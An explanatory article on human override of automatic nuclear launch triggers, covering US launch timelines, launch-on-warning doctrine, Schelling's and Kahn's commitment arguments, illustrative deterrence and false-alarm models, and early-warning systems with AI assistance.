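# Human override of automatic nuclear launch triggers and the choice of a smaller response

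## What a launch trigger is and where a person can depart from it

Nuclear-armed states plan for events that might lead them to fire, such as sensors reporting incoming missiles, a nuclear explosion on their own soil, or an attack that kills their leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Such an event is a trigger condition if a plan or computer program calls for a nuclear launch in response. A person overrides the trigger by declining to carry out that launch as planned, whether by disbelieving the alarm, holding fire, or ordering a smaller response. Their ability to do any of these depends on flight times, surviving weapons, the plans at hand and, increasingly, software.

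Most of what is publicly known about launch procedures concerns the United States, so the American system is the best example. In that system, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons.

### From satellite to silo

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces what happens if Russia, without any preceding crisis, fires a large number of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, and ground stations send the data to three headquarters: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Early warning consists of these satellites and the radars, software and staff that detect and assess an attack. Officers judge how confident they are that the threat is real. If they are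 confident enough, staff connect the president to an emergency conference with whichever advisers they can reach.

A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries the "football", a briefcase that holds a book of prepared strike options. To launch, the president picks an option and proves his identity with a code from a card. A command center at the Pentagon then turns the choice into a short encrypted order for the missile crews. Everything that carries warnings up to the leader and orders down to the forces is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

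In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair gives the duration of these steps in minutes. Blair was a former launch officer who campaigned against prompt launch.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president and call advisers |
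| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and authenticates the order |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
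| 22–27 | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch |

Estimates of the president's share of that half hour vary. The US Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it below ten minutes, Blair's timeline gives seven, and the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, calculates two or three at best. These estimates subtract the time needed for warning and launch from the missiles' flight time, so they depend on how long officers are assumed to need to rule out a false alarm. For the last part of the sequence, a 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive has published, put Minuteman ICBMs at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Blair has them leaving their silos between five and ten minutes after it.

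Missiles from submarines near the US coast could arrive in half the time, according to the Congressional Research Service. In Blair's account, the briefing ends at minute ten, and the first silo missiles fire about five minutes after the president decides. If the incoming missiles take fifteen minutes to arrive, the president has no time to deliberate unless officers shorten the earlier steps.

In the table, the president hears the response options at about minute nine, before the ground radars report between minutes ten and fifteen. US practice calls for confirmation by two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a requirement known as dual phenomenology. A president who used the whole window would have both, but Knight-Boyle points out that one who decided quickly might launch before the ground radars had reported.

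This is also the hardest case, and an unlikely one. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) rated an attempt to disarm the United States in a single attack as the least likely of the extreme situations they examined. They thought a president was more likely to face the choice after an enemy had used nuclear weapons in a regional war. The president would then be under pressure for hours or days, with no fixed moment at which the option to respond disappears.

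### Firing before impact, or waiting

Launching on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. US documents often call a close variant "launch under attack". These terms are so muddled that Chambers and colleagues used "employ before destruction" instead. The case for the practice rests mainly on missiles in silos, which can escape an attack only by being launched, whereas submarines can hide at sea and bombers can take off. In a 1968 history included in the National Security Archive's documents, Strategic Air Command favored a "fire on warning" doctrine in case Soviet submarine-launched missiles struck the ICBM sites. Launch on warning entered the US war plan and official employment policy during the Carter and Reagan administrations.

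The alternative is to ride out an attack, which means waiting until the warheads have landed and then deciding what to do with the surviving forces. Retaliation by those forces is called a second strike.

No rule requires a president to choose the faster course. The Council on Foreign Relations summarizes the case of those who defend the current posture, who stress that US forces can withstand a first attack and that nothing requires a launch when warning arrives. Chambers and colleagues, who want to keep the prompt option, describe a launch as "possible, but not prescribed as the default". They divide the process into assessing the situation, developing and weighing options, and directing the force, and they expect leaders to go back and forth between the first two as the picture changes.

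Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said that the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness". This is compatible with the more relaxed account, because a president may be free to wait while the people and equipment around him work to make a launch possible within minutes. Even the wording of the briefing could influence the decision, and Chambers and colleagues advised against any procedure that pressed a president to decide. They reported that the scripts for these conferences had already become more conversational and less like an interrogation.

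### Three kinds of override

**Rejecting the warning** is the earliest departure, and people well below the president can do it. They need a reason to doubt the data, such as a radar that detects nothing, an attack too small to make sense, or a calm week in world politics. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, overrode a trigger this way in 1983 when he reported a satellite alarm as false. In the American system, analysts weigh the international situation alongside the sensor readings, and a conference of officers can dismiss a warning without involving the president. According to Chambers and colleagues, officers correctly identified every past false missile warning in the United States before the president had to decide whether to launch. That record comes largely from peacetime. In a war, an enemy might already have damaged the satellites and radars, and an attack would seem plausible, so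 officers would have less reason to doubt a warning at the time when a mistaken launch was most likely.

A president can **hold fire** even while believing that the missiles are real. This requires either time or forces that will survive the attack. In Blair's own table, the submarines begin launching some minutes after the first Russian warheads land, even when the president orders a launch as fast as he can. Waiting would put the silo-based ICBMs at risk but leave most of the submarine force intact. Chambers and colleagues concluded that the pressure to fire the ICBMs would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed.

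Surviving weapons are of little use, though, if no one can command them. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut their communications. A president who expected to die in one, or to lose contact with the forces, might feel pressure to launch even if every submarine were safe at sea.

**Ordering a smaller response** means firing fewer weapons, choosing other targets, using only conventional forces, or scheduling the strike for later. Knight-Boyle reports, from interviews with people who have done this planning, that Strategic Command can plan a new strike with a small number of weapons fairly quickly, but could not plan one with hundreds of weapons for new objectives in a crisis, partly because lawyers review even improvised plans. Chambers and colleagues expect leaders to rely on ready-made options when time is shortest. So a president with seven minutes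 to decide can in practice choose a smaller response only if planners wrote one beforehand and an adviser points it out. When Chambers and colleagues wrote, there were few non-nuclear options because the United States had few conventional weapons that could promptly hit strategic targets. The Congressional Research Service notes that, according to outside analysts, more recent reviews have added options, some of them more measured.

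All of this has to happen before the order takes effect. Nobody can recall or disarm an ICBM or a submarine missile in flight.

An override can also be a mistake. Chambers and colleagues count two ways to miscalculate: launching on bad information, and failing to act in time when a strike would have prevented further nuclear attacks. Giving people more room to refuse a launch allows more good refusals and more bad ones. A president who wrongly waits can still fire the surviving forces, while one who launches on a false alarm has started the war.

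### Four degrees of automation

"Automation" covers arrangements with very different consequences for the person who might refuse.

The mildest form of automation is software that advises. It may sort sensor data, predict where warheads will land or display options to a leader. People still decide, but they may accept the output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

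The next degree is a rule that officers or leaders are expected to launch if a certain condition holds, which needs no computer. They can still physically refuse, but they would have to break with the plan and perhaps with everyone else on the line. A strict rule on paper could leave them less room to refuse than sophisticated software that only makes suggestions.

A trigger can also pass launch authority to subordinates. Under predelegation, a leader gives them permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. The Soviet Perimeter system, by most accounts, would have passed the decision to officers in a bunker once it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A person would still have a choice, but might have little information and nobody to consult.

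In the most automated case, a machine launches by itself. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its command system, though "automatic" could mean that a machine would launch or that an officer would do so under standing orders.

Governments more often use a different vocabulary. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. A human is "in the loop" when a weapon system needs an operator to select and authorize targets, and "on the loop" when the system acts without input but a human can step in to stop it. In a fully automated system, the human has no part. These terms are useful at the far end of the scale, where they separate a launch that needs human consent from one that a human can only veto. They are too coarse elsewhere, because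 advisory software, a binding rule and predelegation all keep a human in the loop but leave that person in very different positions. The Arms Control Association notes that nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions of their own.

### Always and never

The standard explanation for why a state would want to reduce people's room to refuse is the always/never dilemma, as the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) calls it in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the US Senate. Deterrence requires that the weapons always be available when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a devastating attack. If an enemy believed that a clever first strike could make them unusable, it would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. Safety requires that the weapons never go off by accident or without authority.

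Measures that serve one goal tend to undermine the other. Predelegation makes a decapitation strike less tempting, but it raises the risk that a confused or disobedient officer will fire. Locks and codes reduce that risk, but if the code never arrives, the weapon can't be used. Feaver sees no permanent solution, only a balance that shifts with technology and a state's adversaries.

The dilemma does not fully cover the danger that a president will believe a false alarm and order a launch. War on the Rocks, a defense publication, phrases the "never" half as no launch without a legal order, and such an order would pass every check of its authenticity. The codes would match, and the safety devices inside the warheads would register a normal flight. The only protection against that error is somebody's decision to reject the warning or to wait, which is why Feaver puts so much emphasis on the human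 part of the system. He told the senators that engineers have for decades been able to take people out of the launch sequence, and that each generation of strategic leaders has judged the idea foolhardy. People add risks of their own, but they can also catch mistakes. He thinks the best reforms give them more time to do so without making the arsenal unusable.

Automation could make it easier or harder for a person to reject a warning, hold fire, or answer with less than the planned attack, and its effect differs for each. Software that compares sensor readings might give an analyst a sound reason to doubt an alarm, or it might make a false alarm look so certain that nobody questions it. Faster detection does little for a leader who wants to hold fire, because missile flight time limits how long he can wait. Chambers and colleagues estimate that even perfect detection would add only seconds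 or minutes. Planning software might offer a president a smaller strike within the few minutes he has to decide, while a rule that ties the trigger to one full-scale plan would remove that option.

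## What theory says about giving up the override

The always/never dilemma assumes that a legitimate leader would want to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Strategists in the 1950s and 1960s were less sure, and worried that an attacker might count on the victim's leaders to hold back. Some of their arguments lead to the odd conclusion that a country can make itself safer by giving up its freedom to choose its response.

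### Why a ruinous threat is hard to believe

Suppose a country threatens to answer any nuclear attack with everything it has. If it is attacked anyway, the threat has failed, and carrying it out will not undo the harm and may well provoke more strikes on whatever survived. The country's leader then has good reasons to answer with less, or to stop and bargain, and the attacker can predict this before attacking. Theorists call this a commitment problem, meaning that the best plan to announce before an attack is not the best plan to carry out after it.

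The problem is worse when the threat protects another country. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) illustrates this with Charles de Gaulle's doubt that the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

The classic treatment is *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), first published in 1960. Schelling wrote that the purpose of a strategic threat is "deterrence *ex ante*, not revenge *ex post*". To make such a threat credible, a country has to show that it would be forced to act, or arrange matters so that it would want to. American troops in Europe made the threat credible by serving as a "trip wire" that would pull the United States into a European war whatever its leaders preferred at the time.

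Automating the launch is an extreme version of the same move. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader who hands the launch to a computer ties his own hands, because the computer won't factor in the consequences of nuclear war unless programmers include them. They say predelegation also ties a leader's hands, as do public threats that would embarrass him if he backed down. Their survey experiments gave the idea some support, but not consistently.

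An attacker may also doubt that the victim will be able to reply at all. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, argue that automation looks more attractive to a country the more it fears losing its second strike. A leader with that fear wants some reply to be possible after he is dead or out of contact, and may not want to bind himself.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

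In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the logic of commitment to its extreme. He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would be buried deep underground and connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set it off. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

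Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, the think tank he helped to found. The machine meets the first four requirements but is not controllable. It is frightening and inexorable by design, persuasive because an enemy would easily understand it, and cheap at the price Kahn invented for it. He set aside the risk of accidents, calling coding errors an important technical consideration.

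His complaint was that if deterrence broke down, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with nobody able to step in and make a final decision. He thought that even without the computer, and with reliable human control, the device was "still not controllable enough", because it would give a few individuals power over every life on Earth. Adding a human override therefore answers only half of his objection, because the person at the switch could refuse to destroy the world but could not order a smaller response.

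Kahn also described a more ambitious version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its computer would monitor world affairs and destroy the Earth if the Soviet Union broke any rule in a published criminal code. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own, and the two codes would conflict immediately because the first rule in each would forbid the other side's machine. A milder device, the Homicide Pact Machine, would only guarantee that the attacker and the victim destroyed each other. Kahn considered the Homicide Pact Machine dangerous because some people no longer found the idea bizarre.

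Kahn thought most decision-makers would rather accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy a Doomsday Machine. He based this only on his impressions from talking to them, and much of the reluctance he described comes from how extreme the example is. An automatic system that fired a few dozen weapons would kill far fewer people than a Doomsday Machine but would still leave nobody to intervene.

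### Leaving something to chance

Schelling looked for a threat that a sane person could make credibly. If one of two people in a boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe it. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it creates a real risk of drowning that neither person fully controls, without requiring the person rocking it to decide to drown anyone. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he described nuclear crises as a "competition in risk taking", a phrase that Schwartz and Horowitz take up.

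He also worked out that the best such threat is the smallest one that works. The following example uses his formula with illustrative numbers. An opponent who defies a threat gains 1 if nothing happens and loses 9 if the punishment follows. A 10% chance of punishment leaves him indifferent, so any higher chance should deter him. The threatener gains 1 if the opponent complies but also loses 9 if the punishment follows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the threat fails for reasons unrelated to its size, such as the message never arriving. Threatening certain punishment then gives the threatener an average result of −1, while threatening an 11% chance gives about +0.6.

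A country might fight a limited war that carries a one-in-twenty chance of becoming an all-out nuclear war. If the enemy presses on anyway, both sides still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that outcome.

Schelling's purest example is a black box with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner starts it and tells the Soviets that it will spin once a day, with a known chance of starting total war, until they meet his demands. He can't stop it. Schelling noted that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, because the enemy has less reason to prolong the danger to test the owner's nerve. But the box starts running at once, whereas Kahn's machine waits for an attack, so the daily odds must be low enough to give the enemy time to comply.

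In Schelling's argument, the element of chance has to come from outside the leader's control, such as from a false alarm, a panic, a mechanical failure or an officer's mischief. Uncertainty about whether the leader will choose to retaliate does not qualify. A country that says it *may* act admits that it still has the choice, so the enemy can try to guess what it will prefer when the moment comes, and a leader facing ruin may well prefer restraint. This is a difficulty for anyone designing an override, because the override is supposed to catch the same failures that give the threat its force.

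The political scientist Robert Powell put these ideas into formal models in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). He distinguished this kind of brinkmanship from a strategy of limited retaliation, in which leaders stay in control throughout. They inflict limited damage, which is easier to threaten credibly than a suicidal attack, and rely on the prospect of more to make the enemy stop. Schelling had sketched the same possibility in 1960 and complained that few people had analyzed it seriously. Leaders using this strategy must be able to order a smaller response and then decide again after the enemy has answered, so a machine programmed with one full-scale plan could not carry it out.

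### How much override deterrence can bear

A small model can make the trade-off concrete. Its numbers are invented and describe no real country.

An attacker stands to gain *G*. Full retaliation would cost it *L*, and a smaller response would cost it *S*. The attacker believes that the defender will substitute the smaller response with probability *q*. Deterrence holds if the cost the attacker expects is greater than its gain:

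(1 − *q*)*L* + *qS* > *G*

Let full retaliation cost 100 and the smaller response 20.

| Attacker's gain | Deterrence holds if the chance of a smaller response is |
|---|---|
| 10 | anything up to and including 100% |
| 30 | below 87.5% |
| 60 | below 50% |
| 90 | below 12.5% |
| 100 or more | no value is low enough |

When the attacker would gain only 10, it is deterred even if it is certain the response will be the smaller one, so automation adds no deterrence. At a gain of 30, the defender can be quite likely to choose the smaller response and still deter the attack. Deterrence requires almost certain full retaliation only when the attacker's gain is nearly as large as its loss from being destroyed. If the gain exceeds that loss, no threat in the model deters the attack.

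How much an override weakens deterrence depends on what the defender does instead of retaliating in full. If the defender holds fire altogether, *S* is zero, and deterring an attacker who would gain 30 requires the chance of restraint to stay below 70%. If planners have a smaller response that would cost the attacker 40, the same gain is never worth the attack, even if the attacker is certain of restraint. A better limited option, nuclear or conventional, can therefore provide some of the deterrence that people might otherwise seek from automation.

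All of this assumes that the defender can retaliate. Suppose the defender is certain to retaliate fully if it can, but the attacker thinks its first strike has a 75% chance of preventing any response. The attacker's expected loss then falls from 100 to 25, so attacking for a gain of 30 becomes tempting. A country that fears decapitation worries about this case. Automating the launch might make retaliation more likely, but so might hidden submarines and sturdier communications, which leave the decision with people.

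### The price in false alarms

Suppose the sensors produce one serious false alarm every hundred years. A fully automatic system would run a 1% risk each year of starting a war by mistake. If people stop four out of five false alarms, the yearly risk is 0.2%. Over fifty years, the risk grows to roughly 40% for the automatic system and just under 10% with human override.

Removing the human override therefore adds 0.8 percentage points to the yearly risk. If both wars are equally bad, automation is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly risk of a deliberate attack by more than that. Where that risk is already below 0.8% a year, automation would raise the total risk.

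The chance that a leader shows restraint after a real attack can differ from the chance after a false alarm. Suppose a leader ignores the evidence and holds back four times in five, whether or not the attack is real. An attacker would then expect to lose 36, which deters it from seizing a gain of 30 but not a gain of 40. Suppose instead that the leader's staff expose four false alarms in five, and the leader chooses the smaller response after only one real attack in five. The yearly risk of a mistaken war is still 0.2%, but the attacker now expects to lose 84. An override that separates real attacks from false alarms can therefore protect against mistaken war as well as an indiscriminate one does, while weakening deterrence much less.

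### What a warning is worth

Telling real attacks from false alarms is harder than the quality of modern sensors might suggest. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If it sounds the alarm, how likely is a real attack?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the answer depend on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If that prior probability is *p*, then:

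chance the attack is real = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

In a calm period the prior might be one in a million on any given day. A million such days would include roughly one attack and a thousand false alarms, so an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis the prior might be one in a hundred, and an alarm from the same sensor would have a 91% chance of being real.

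| Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | One sensor alarms | Two independent sensors alarm | One alarms, an independent one stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

The second sensor in the table is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent. In the calm case, its alarm raises the chance of a real attack from 0.1% to 49%. If the two sensors share a fault, so that a false alarm from one is accompanied by a false alarm from the other nine times in ten, the second alarm raises the chance only to 0.11%. This is the reason for dual phenomenology. Two satellites of the same design could both mistake sunlight for rocket plumes, but a radar is unlikely to make that mistake.

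A missing detection is also evidence. In the crisis case, the figure would fall from 91% to 9% if an independent radar that should have detected the missiles by now had not done so.

The weak point is the prior, the assumed daily chance of a nuclear attack. Nobody can measure it, so an analyst has to judge it from politics and intelligence. With the same sensor evidence, changing the prior from one in a thousand to one in a hundred can raise the calculated probability of an attack from 50 percent to about 90 percent.

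Even with a good estimate of the chance that an attack is real, the decision to launch also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If waiting through a real attack would do a twentieth of the harm of starting a war by mistake, launching makes sense only when the chance of a real attack is above about 95%. At 91%, the leader should wait. Forces that can survive an attack reduce the harm of waiting and so raise the threshold. Schelling's condition for when a player should attack first compares the same two harms.

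He also showed how the threshold can fall when two countries fear each other. A warning system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A country that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will accept more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to do the same, so both end up less safe even though each acts sensibly. In the symmetrical version of his model, the two would do best by agreeing to have no warning systems, provided that neither prefers winning by surprise to staying at peace.

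Such a bargain would be hard to enforce because inspectors can count radars but can't see how long a government intends to wait to be sure of an attack. Schelling added that some technical improvements could raise both sides' false-alarm rates.

### Published estimates of inadvertent war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. They used a fault tree, a method from nuclear power safety that traces which combinations of events lead to disaster. They gave each uncertain input a range of values and ran 10,000 random combinations. In one version leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and in the other only during a US-Russian crisis. The preprint of the paper reports these yearly probabilities:

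| When a mistaken launch is possible | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and Barrett and colleagues put less weight on particular values than on ranges and trends. Forty years without a mistaken launch does little to narrow the estimates. If the chance of a mistaken launch were 0.9% a year, a record that long would have a probability of about 70%. At 2% a year the probability would be about 45%, and at 7% about 5%, so only the highest estimates look doubtful.

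Barrett and colleagues had some data on the frequency of alarms from 1977 to 1983, which came from earlier models. Weir, Gafford and Marsh had built one of these, described in *The probability of accidental nuclear war*, after six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980. Barrett and colleagues had almost no data on how often leaders would override a serious false alarm, which is the number that matters most here. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists one relevant case from calm periods, the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. From that single refusal to launch, their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three. They found no case from a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which averages one in two.

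Roughly half of the mean risk in the estimates still falls during crises, though on the model's inputs the two countries spend an average of only about fourteen hours a year in one. One reason is the way warning staff combine evidence. According to an account by Blair that Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and a positive reading from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. During a crisis, intelligence would already count as positive, so one faulty sensor could be enough to justify high confidence. Staff might even treat a sensor that stopped working as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues compare the intelligence to the prior in a Bayesian calculation like the one above.

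In the model, having more time to resolve alarms reduces the risk considerably. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If only one did, it would fall to 0.5%. Halving the number of false alarms would reduce the risk by less than half, partly because the model uses past alarms to estimate how likely officers are to dismiss the next one. With fewer dismissed alarms on record, there is less evidence that they would.

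*A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) later widened the question to nuclear war from any cause. It set out 14 interrelated scenarios, covering deliberate attacks, escalation from conventional war and several kinds of false alarm. Baum and colleagues did not estimate the total probability, which they thought would take more analysis than one paper could hold.

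### Limited attacks, bluffs and frightened leaders

A defender known to have smaller responses may invite smaller attacks. In the deterrence model, an attacker that would gain 15 from a limited strike will not launch it if the smaller response would inflict a loss of 20, but will if the loss would be only 10 and full retaliation is ruled out. Threatening full retaliation against every small attack brings back the original problem that the attacker may not believe the threat. It is more practical to ensure that the smaller response would inflict a greater loss than the attacker could gain from a limited strike.

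The model also leaves out the possibility that the conflict continues after a smaller response. Schelling counted two harms from a limited nuclear reprisal, the damage itself and the added risk of all-out war. If a response that inflicts a loss of 20 also has a one-in-four chance of growing into a full exchange that inflicts a loss of 100, the attacker should expect to lose 40. The higher expected loss strengthens deterrence, but the defender also runs the risk of a full exchange.

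Krepon (2009), a founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, criticized Cold War writing on escalation for its "badly mistaken" assumption that the Soviet side would respect the rungs of an imagined ladder (forty-four of them in Kahn's version). If he was right, a president who orders a smaller response may reduce the damage much less than planned. Researchers can use war games to study how often escalation follows, but they can't check the results against a real limited nuclear exchange because none has happened.

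A state might also announce an automatic system while secretly keeping a human veto. In theory, this bluff provides both deterrence, which depends on what the attacker believes about *q*, and safety, which depends on what people would really do. But the claim is hard to make convincing because, as Schelling observed, proving a commitment can mean showing the enemy evidence that helps him defeat it. Without proof, an enemy may suspect the hidden veto, and could equally doubt a system that really was automatic. The bluff is also dangerous if it works, because a rival who believes that a machine is ready to fire on a false alarm has a new reason to strike first.

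A country can deter an attack by keeping its alert status secret, which is easier than falsely claiming to have an automatic launch machine. Barrett and colleagues modeled a proposal by the arms control analyst Pavel Podvig for forces to go on and off alert covertly. An enemy couldn't tell when the forces were off alert, so it would have to assume they were always fully ready. In the model, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5% if both countries spent half their time at lowered alert.

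The deterrence inequality also assumes that the attacker weighs the consequences. If the attacker is deluded or attacks by mistake, automatic retaliation fails to prevent the attack and guarantees a full war. This was part of Schelling's reason for preferring moderate threats. He also found that calculating players can stay calm even if each thinks the other might attack irrationally. In his example, a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, and both players hold back as long as each thinks the chance of an irrational attack by the other is below 50%. Frightened people behave differently, as in Schelling's example of a householder and an armed burglar who each grow more likely to shoot as the other looks more nervous.

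In a footnote, he considered what would happen if the householder knew that the burglar's ammunition might be wet. A chance that the other man will fail to shoot even when he should makes both safer, because it gives each less reason to shoot first. A human override that a rival knows about could have the same effect. The inequality leaves this out, because hesitation enters it only as a loss of deterrence.

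Fear also affects the people who are supposed to override the trigger. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias in a crisis. In the model, that bias would reduce the share of false alarms people stop from four in five toward none, even though a human would still have to approve every launch.

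## How early-warning systems work and what AI is being added

Early-warning software flags data for attention before an officer looks at a missile track, and AI would add to that sorting. The number of false alarms people stop therefore depends partly on what the software passes on to them.

### From heat to a track

In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) expects the first sign of a missile attack on the United States to come from the infrared satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). These satellites can detect a rocket's exhaust only while its engines burn, which for an ICBM is a few minutes. The warheads then coast through space, and ground radars detect them once they rise above the radars' horizon. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England watch the shortest routes over the Arctic, while others in Massachusetts and California watch for missiles launched from submarines.

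Computers handle most of the next stage. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), describes software that searches the sensor data for signs of a launch. If a reading, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic path, crosses a preset threshold, the system automatically issues an alert. The software then calculates each object's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to impact. These predictions work well for a coasting warhead, because gravity alone determines its path. Predictions made while the engine is still burning are rough, because the path can still change. A hypersonic glider can keep turning even after its rocket has burned out.

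Analysts check these results, and software compares the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is genuine. Officers at centers such as the National Military Command Center compare the alert with further sources before they pass it on. Any of these people can reject a track. But they never see signals that fall below the threshold, so the engineers who set it make part of the decision years in advance.

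Hays describes a series of conferences that follow if the alert is not dismissed. The first assesses the warning data. As the signs of a launch grow firmer, a missile attack conference coordinates responses, and a final conference oversees the sending of nuclear orders. Someone who doubts the warning can probably object most easily in the first conference, while participants are still assessing whether it is real. In the second, the same objection interrupts people who are preparing to respond.

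Saltini and colleagues also list automation later in the chain, where software tracks the readiness of the forces, displays response options and their consequences, and composes the coded launch message once a person has decided. The software does not make the decision to launch, but it lets preparations continue while people are still debating the warning.

### Two kinds of sensor, but not at the same moment

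According to Saltini and colleagues, the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That can't be a strict condition for involving the president, because in Blair's timeline staff call him before the ground radars have detected anything. Hays writes that data from the SBIRS satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

The two accounts are consistent if a satellite warning is enough to start the conferences and dual phenomenology is a standard for confirming an attack. Staff could help a leader who doubts the alarm by telling him the minute when the first radar should detect something. If the radar has detected nothing by then, that is evidence against an attack.

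Two satellite networks with different orbits and builders may not be fully independent, because they can still share an infrared detection method, a software supplier or a data link.

Hays also describes detectors, carried mainly on GPS satellites, that register nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. They provide evidence only after a detonation. A president who had waited could learn from their data whether warheads had really exploded and where, which he would need to know to choose a smaller response. Hays reports that work to modernize these detectors has lagged behind the rest.

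The United States is also replacing a small number of very capable satellites with many more sensors in different orbits. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called the SBIRS satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". More sensors should make the network harder to blind and give anyone who doubts an alarm more ways to check it. But many of the newer networks lack the formal certification for nuclear use that SBIRS has, which tests whether a system will perform as intended even under attack. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to lower-quality data from uncertified sensors, and how anyone could certify a system in which AI helps combine the data. He finds that the military is deploying these networks faster than it can answer these questions.

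### American, Russian and Chinese warning

American coverage is strongest to the north. The United States closed two southern-facing radars, in Texas and Georgia, and Hays notes that analysts see an exploitable gap there. In the summer of 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit before descending, so it could approach from the south. Satellites might still detect the launch, but with fewer radars on that side, officers would be less likely to get independent confirmation. According to Hays, an intercontinental attack would allow 15 to 30 minutes of warning, while some submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles would allow only minutes.

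Russia also combines satellites and radars, but its satellites have a weaker record. Its last Soviet-designed warning satellites stopped working in 2014, and it depended on radar until it launched the first of a new series, called Tundra, in November 2015. If Russian radars detect American ICBMs about as far into their flight as American radars detect Russian ones, a Russian leader without satellites would have no warning for the first ten to fifteen minutes of a half-hour flight and could not check the radar data against satellite data. War can also disable sensors. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia.

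Russia's published deterrence policy, revised in November 2024, lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as one condition under which it might use nuclear weapons. The policy permits a nuclear response in that case but does not require one, and whoever assesses the data must judge whether it is reliable.

China long kept a small force that would ride out an attack. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, describes progress toward what the Chinese call "early warning counterstrike", which resembles launch on warning. The report says China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command center within three to four minutes. Those times are close to the times for the first steps in Blair's American timeline. The Pentagon also judged that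 China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. A first strike could destroy those missiles, which gives China a reason to fire them early.

This American estimate covers what Chinese forces are becoming able to do, but gives little indication of how long Chinese leaders would wait or how readily they would dismiss an alarm. Earlier editions of the same report, drawing on Chinese military writings, described several command bodies staffed by people between the sensors and the launch. Saltini and colleagues add that China has less Cold War equipment to work around and can introduce modern technology faster than the United States or Russia. Its officers also have much less experience of running such a system and of its false alarms.

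### What is in service and what is still a plan

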